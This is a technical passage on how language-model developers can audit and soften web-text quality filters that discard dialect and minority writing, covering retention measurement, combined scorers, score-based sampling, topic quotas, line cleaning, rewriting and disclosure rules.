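The audit starts with a random sample of the pool, drawn before any filter runs. For each page, the developer records every score and the filter that rejected it. Sampling only the final scorer's rejects would miss pages lost to language identification and hand-written rules, which remove most of the text. Keeping such records takes few resources. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on a small model trained on a single GPU, gives the number of records that its quality stage examined (9,653,444) and kept (2,961,947), along with the main reasons for rejection.

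Sampling error is the main problem at this stage, because the groups of interest are rare. If a filter keeps 10% of a group's pages, an estimate based on 1,000 of the group's pages will usually be within two percentage points of that rate, but an estimate based on 30 could be off by 11. Deas and colleagues' detector flagged 0.03% of FineWeb as African American Language (AAL). A developer would have to label about 3.3 million pages to find 1,000 from a group that rare.

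The developer then labels each page's topic, source, region and language variety. Topic labels are the easiest to produce. *CuraWeb* used GPT-4o to label 500,000 pages and trained a small model to label the rest. Web addresses identify sources, and a site's "About" page often names a country.

Language variety is much harder to detect, and false alarms can badly distort the result. In the hypothetical case below, a detector flags 10,000 pages as AAL, and 42% of them actually are, which is roughly the rate for Deas and colleagues' detector on C4. Most of the false alarms are keyword lists, which the filter is right to reject.

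| Pages | Kept | Discarded | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged pages | 394 | 9,606 | 3.9% |
| Pages that really contain AAL | 336 | 3,864 | 8.0% |
| False alarms | 58 | 5,742 | 1.0% |

By the detector's labels, the filter keeps 3.9% of AAL pages, but the true rate is 8%. AAL speakers can help correct this estimate by checking a few hundred flagged pages from each side of the filter's threshold. They will find AAL in about 85% of the kept pages and 40% of the discarded ones, and the developer can use those shares to correct the 3.9% to 8%. This doesn't correct for AAL pages that the detector missed. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of those misses, because a detector can be highly accurate while never finding a rare group. Similarly, two of AlOtaibi and colleagues' Arabic scorers were accurate but found no good pages.

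Once the sample is labeled, the developer compares the share of each group's pages that the filter retains at several thresholds, such as keeping 50%, 10% and 1% of the pool. This needs no new labels or scores and shows how quickly a group's pages disappear as the filter gets stricter. The estimates are noisiest at strict thresholds, since a 1% retention rate leaves only ten of a group's 1,000 sampled pages.

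The same labels can show which stage of a pipeline causes a loss. The CuraWeb team measured the spread of topics by entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of pages on topic *i*. Entropy was 4.44 bits in Common Crawl and 4.42 after rule-based filtering, the first model-based filter and deduplication. It fell to 4.33 when the team removed pages with little educational or practical value, and to 4.30 after the final sampling. FineWeb-Edu's entropy was 3.73. Entropy doesn't show which topics shrank. CuraWeb's first model-based filter hardly changed it, but cut games, reference pages and online communities much more than average.

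To allow for differences in subject matter, the developer calculates retention within each topic, then averages the results using the same mix of topics for every group. In the earlier hypothetical of city and rural pages, weighting the two topics equally turns retention rates of 25% and 10% into 17.5% for both groups. The adjusted rate shows whether the filter treats similar pages differently, but it can hide the fact that the filter still removes most of the rural pages. An audit should therefore report both the adjusted and unadjusted rates.

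Speakers of the language variety and experts in the subject then have to judge whether the discarded pages were worth keeping. They read pages from both sides of the threshold without seeing the scores. A large model can make a first pass. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used one to assess 5,000 pages and found that 31–65% of the pages dropped by each hand-written rule were worth keeping. But large models have rated African American Language less favourably than mainstream English in other tests, so they can't replace speakers. Several people should read each page because speakers can disagree, as Deas and colleagues' annotators often did. Speakers could also write the same passage in two varieties of English to test whether the dialect itself lowers the score.

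The last step is to train small models with and without the disputed pages. A good design uses three datasets of equal size: the filter's selection, the same selection with some pages replaced by disputed ones, and the same selection with those pages replaced by random pages the filter discarded. Comparing the last two shows whether any benefit comes from the disputed pages in particular or simply from a looser filter. Mohri and colleagues point out that nobody can test every subset of a pool, so the earlier steps have to identify the pages worth testing.

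In the ReScraper experiments, training a model with 400 million parameters took 26 hours of H200 processor time, and training one with 1.4 billion took 240. Comparing three datasets with five runs each would therefore take 390 hours at the smaller size. Repeated runs matter because scores vary with the random seed. Yu and colleagues' average benchmark score, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, had a standard deviation of about 0.004 between seeds, so two single runs could easily differ by 0.01 by chance.

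Benchmark averages can hide the loss of a group's language. They can also rise because a scorer favours leaked test questions, a risk that *Gaperon* demonstrated. The developer should therefore measure how well each model predicts new writing by the group and answers questions on its subjects. Mohri and colleagues' experiments showed that results from small models still may not hold for large ones.

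### Combining scorers

If an audit finds that one scorer rejects useful pages, a developer can add others that select different pages. *Nemotron-CC*, a paper from Nvidia, reports that two popular scorers mostly select different pages. In one Common Crawl snapshot, 11.4 million pages received a high-quality rating from FineWeb-Edu's scorer, DCLM's scorer or both. Only 10.1% of those pages received it from both, while 54.4% received it from DCLM's alone and 35.4% from FineWeb-Edu's alone.

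Nvidia's team combined DCLM's scorer with two new educational-value classifiers, each trained on a different large model's ratings. Each scorer sorted the pages into 20 equal bands, and a page received the highest band that any of the three gave it. The individual scorers rated 9% to 14% of tokens as high quality, and the combination rated 25% that way. The team then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens that included one of these selections. The models averaged 59.4% on benchmarks with the combined selection and 58.0% to 58.4% with the individual ones. The team didn't test which groups of writers had more of their text kept.

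Combining scorers helps most when they reject different pages, and much less when they all undervalue the same dialect. Suppose three scorers each keep 10% of majority pages and 3.7% of minority pages, as in the earlier example where the groups' average scores were half a standard deviation apart, and that their decisions are independent within each group. Keeping every page that at least one scorer accepts raises the rates to 27% and 11%. More minority pages survive, but majority pages are still 2.5 times as likely to survive, compared with 2.7 times under one scorer. If the developer then tightens all three thresholds until only 10% of majority pages survive, the ratio rises to 3.3, so fewer minority pages survive than under a single scorer that keeps the same share of majority pages.

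The choice of extra scorer also matters. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (*FLUX*, 2026) keep a page if either DCLM's scorer or a second scorer accepts it. Their full pipeline kept 50 billion tokens from one snapshot, compared with 40 billion for DCLM's. However, they trained the second scorer to find pages similar to the practice questions of nine benchmarks, then evaluated their models on those benchmarks, so the models' higher scores are not evidence that the extra pages included rare or minority writing.

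### Sampling by score

A developer can also turn scores into probabilities, so that low-scoring pages have some chance of surviving. GPT-3's random threshold was an early version. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, tested a gentler one, which selects a page with score *s* with a probability proportional to

exp(*s* / τ)

where the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and τ controls how much they matter. As τ approaches zero, the method keeps only the top pages, and a very large τ amounts to random selection. With τ = 2, a half-deviation gap between two groups makes a majority page about 1.3 times as likely to be chosen, instead of the 2.7 times that results from a threshold keeping a tenth of majority pages.

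The team scored pages for writing style, facts and trivia, educational value and required expertise. They then applied the scores to the websites in Lucy and colleagues' study and selected a tenth of the pages by each of two methods. If a page's subject did not affect its selection, each figure in the table would be 10%.

| Score | Subject of page | Kept by sampling (τ = 2) | Kept by taking the top tenth |
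|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | Art and galleries | 14% | 31% |
| Writing style | Cars | 7% | 1% |
| Educational value | Children | 14% | 32% |
| Educational value | Furniture and jewellery | 7% | 2% |
| Required expertise | Research and universities | 18% | 47% |
| Required expertise | Events | 7% | 2% |

Sampling narrowed the gaps but didn't close them. Sampling with the expertise score kept 22% of pages by postdoctoral fellows and 6% of pages by people who called themselves "mommy".

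Sampling also preserved more of what models learn than taking only the top-scoring pages. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens chosen from 260 billion. When they selected pages by educational-value score, both methods gave an average accuracy of 46.7%, compared with 44.9% for random selection. But on the Wikipedia part of the original collection, perplexity (lower is better) was 9.5 after random selection or sampling and 18.7 after taking the top pages. The collection's Wikipedia text covers several languages, and the scorer favoured English, which may explain much of that difference.

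Among the remedies that researchers have tested by training models, only this one appears to have published retention rates for groups of website owners. The team didn't test the models on those groups' writing. The pool had already been cleaned, so the same method would let in much more spam if applied to a raw crawl.

Developers now use score-weighted selection, though often in a stricter form. For Beam, Reflection assigned a repeat rate to each of 20 quality tiers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that this requires a scorer that ranks pages reliably over its whole range, not only near a threshold. *Olmo 3* describes a similar curve that removes the bottom 40% of each topic. CuraWeb's sampling formula also makes low-scoring pages much less likely to be selected. According to the *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025), that model's developers repeated pages based on each quality signal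 separately and then merged the results, so a page strong in one respect could gain weight without a high overall score.

### Quotas within topics

Ranking pages within topics stops science pages from displacing hobby pages. This takes little extra work once the developer has topic labels. *Organize the Web* found that controlling the mix of topics and formats greatly improved scores on everyday common sense without lowering academic scores. In image datasets, class quotas have raised accuracy on the worst-performing class but somewhat lowered average accuracy.

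Olmo 3's developers rank documents within each topic but set each topic's share of the training mix separately, so the ranking alone doesn't guarantee that a small topic keeps its original share. CuraWeb's developers also treat subjects differently, but in hand-written rules. They exempt mathematics, science and code pages, and for other pages they lowered the required share of alphabetic characters from 80% to 26%. These and other changes raised the share of documents the rules kept from 32.6% to 87.3%.

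These quotas protect only the categories that a developer defines. If "home and hobbies" is one topic, recipes can still crowd out beekeeping. If a filter gives pages in a dialect low scores on every topic, the dialect would need its own quota, which would depend on an unreliable detector. With the detector in the hypothetical audit, more than half of the protected pages would not be in the dialect. If a topic has little useful text, a quota can also force a developer to repeat a few good pages many times or accept junk.

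### Cleaning lines instead of dropping pages

Many discarded pages contain useful text next to advertisements or menus. The clearest measure of this loss comes from research on removing a subject on purpose. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical, so dropping whole documents would have discarded the other half too.

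FLUX removes boilerplate line by line where possible. Gowtham and colleagues compared four versions of their pipeline by training 530-million-parameter models on 10.6 billion tokens from each.

| Filtering | Tokens left, in billions | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Web address and language only | 42.4 | 41.76 |
| Whole-page rules added | 23.4 | 44.24 |
| More whole-page rules and some line cleaning added | 21.0 | 44.68 |
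| Fewer whole-page rules, more line cleaning | 27.2 | 45.45 |

The last version kept 16% more text than the whole-page rules alone and scored higher. It also dropped C4's list of banned words, which could help minority writers, but the team reported only token counts and benchmark scores.

FLUX still discards a page if cleaning removes more than 5% of its tokens. A 400-word forum thread with 25 words of menu text would exceed that limit, so FLUX still discards many mixed pages. However, the whole pipeline takes little compute, using 47 hours of processor time per terabyte compared with 296 for DCLM's.

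### Rewriting weak pages

If deleting lines isn't enough, a language model can rewrite the page. ReScraper, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, first extracts a page's main text, then keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites it. Yu and colleagues trained it to rewrite pages that another model would have deleted but that FineWeb-Edu's scorer rated at least 1 out of 5. This saves a badly written explanation of web design, but probably not a short story or family anecdote with little educational value.

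Adding ReScraper's rewritten pages to the output of its other operations raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 0.252 to 0.273. But processing 18 million pages took 494 hours of H200 time, about twice as long as training that model. The processing time matters less for a developer who reuses the cleaned text to train larger models.

For the Nemotron-CC dataset, Nvidia's team had a model rewrite 403 billion tokens of low-scoring text in the style of Wikipedia. This raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 54.0% but lowered MMLU from 48.2% to 47.1%. The team didn't check the rewritten pages against the originals, and it warns that they may contain false information and be less diverse.

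Rewriting can remove the dialect from minority writing, even though a topic audit would still count the page as kept. If a model changes "he be driving" to "he is driving", it replaces the dialect and loses the habitual meaning. Yu and colleagues found that ReScraper's rewrites were close in meaning to the originals, with an average embedding similarity of 0.89, and that the finished dataset had a high share of distinct phrases. Neither measure can show whether a dialect survived. An audit of language variety should therefore count a standardised page as lost. Developers could avoid the problem by keeping the original alongside the rewrite.

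### Rating clusters with a large model

*TBDFiltering* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) uses a tree of clusters to reduce how many passages a large model has to rate, instead of training a small scorer to copy the large model's ratings. The method groups passages with similar embeddings, then merges the groups into larger ones over several levels. Starting at the top of the tree, it has the large model rate up to 100 random passages from a cluster. It keeps the whole cluster if the average rating is high, drops it if the average is low, and otherwise splits it and repeats the process on the parts.

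The large model rated less than 10% of the passages, but for a collection as big as FineWeb that could still mean hundreds of millions of ratings. Models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters performed 1–5% better, in relative terms, than models trained on random samples.

The method can lose rare good pages because it decides on whole clusters. If 1% of a cluster's passages are valuable, a sample of 100 will contain none of them 37% of the time, and even if it contains one, the average will barely change. The mathematical guarantee covers only averages. If each passage is either good or bad, then with probability 1 − δ the share of good passages among those discarded is at most

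α + √(ln(1.3*K*/δ) / *N*)

where α is the threshold for dropping a cluster, *K* is the number of final clusters and *N* is the number of passages rated in each. With α = 0.2, *N* = 100, *K* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.52, so the guarantee alone would allow about half of the discarded passages to be good. Busa-Fekete and colleagues used less cautious error estimates in practice, and the real loss may be far smaller.

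A dialect might benefit if its pages formed a separate cluster that the large model rated fairly. If the model were biased against the dialect, the method would remove the whole cluster. The team tested only benchmark performance and lists diversity as one possible later addition.

### What developers publish

Outsiders can audit a filter only if they can see what it removed. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, found that knowledge of effective methods had become concentrated in a few organisations, many of which didn't share it. Some developers have since released more. Nvidia published Nemotron-CC divided by quality level, including the low-scoring text, and released its new scorers. CuraWeb's developers report document counts and topic shares at successive stages. *FineWeb2* (2025) gives removal rates for pages grouped by how many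 near-copies they had, and its developers used those rates to decide how often to repeat the surviving pages. None of these releases gives retention rates by dialect or group of writers.

No law appears to require such figures. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the official template covers data sources and the removal of illegal content, not pages that a quality filter rejected. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to disclose whether they cleaned or modified their datasets and why. They can comply without describing what they discarded. Datasheets for Datasets, a voluntary documentation standard, comes closer because it includes questions about whether the creators saved the raw data and where others can find it.

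Publishing discarded text can raise copyright and privacy problems. For pages from Common Crawl, a developer could instead publish the web addresses of a random sample of rejected pages, along with each page's snapshot, its scores and the filter that rejected it. Auditors could then retrieve the text from the archive.
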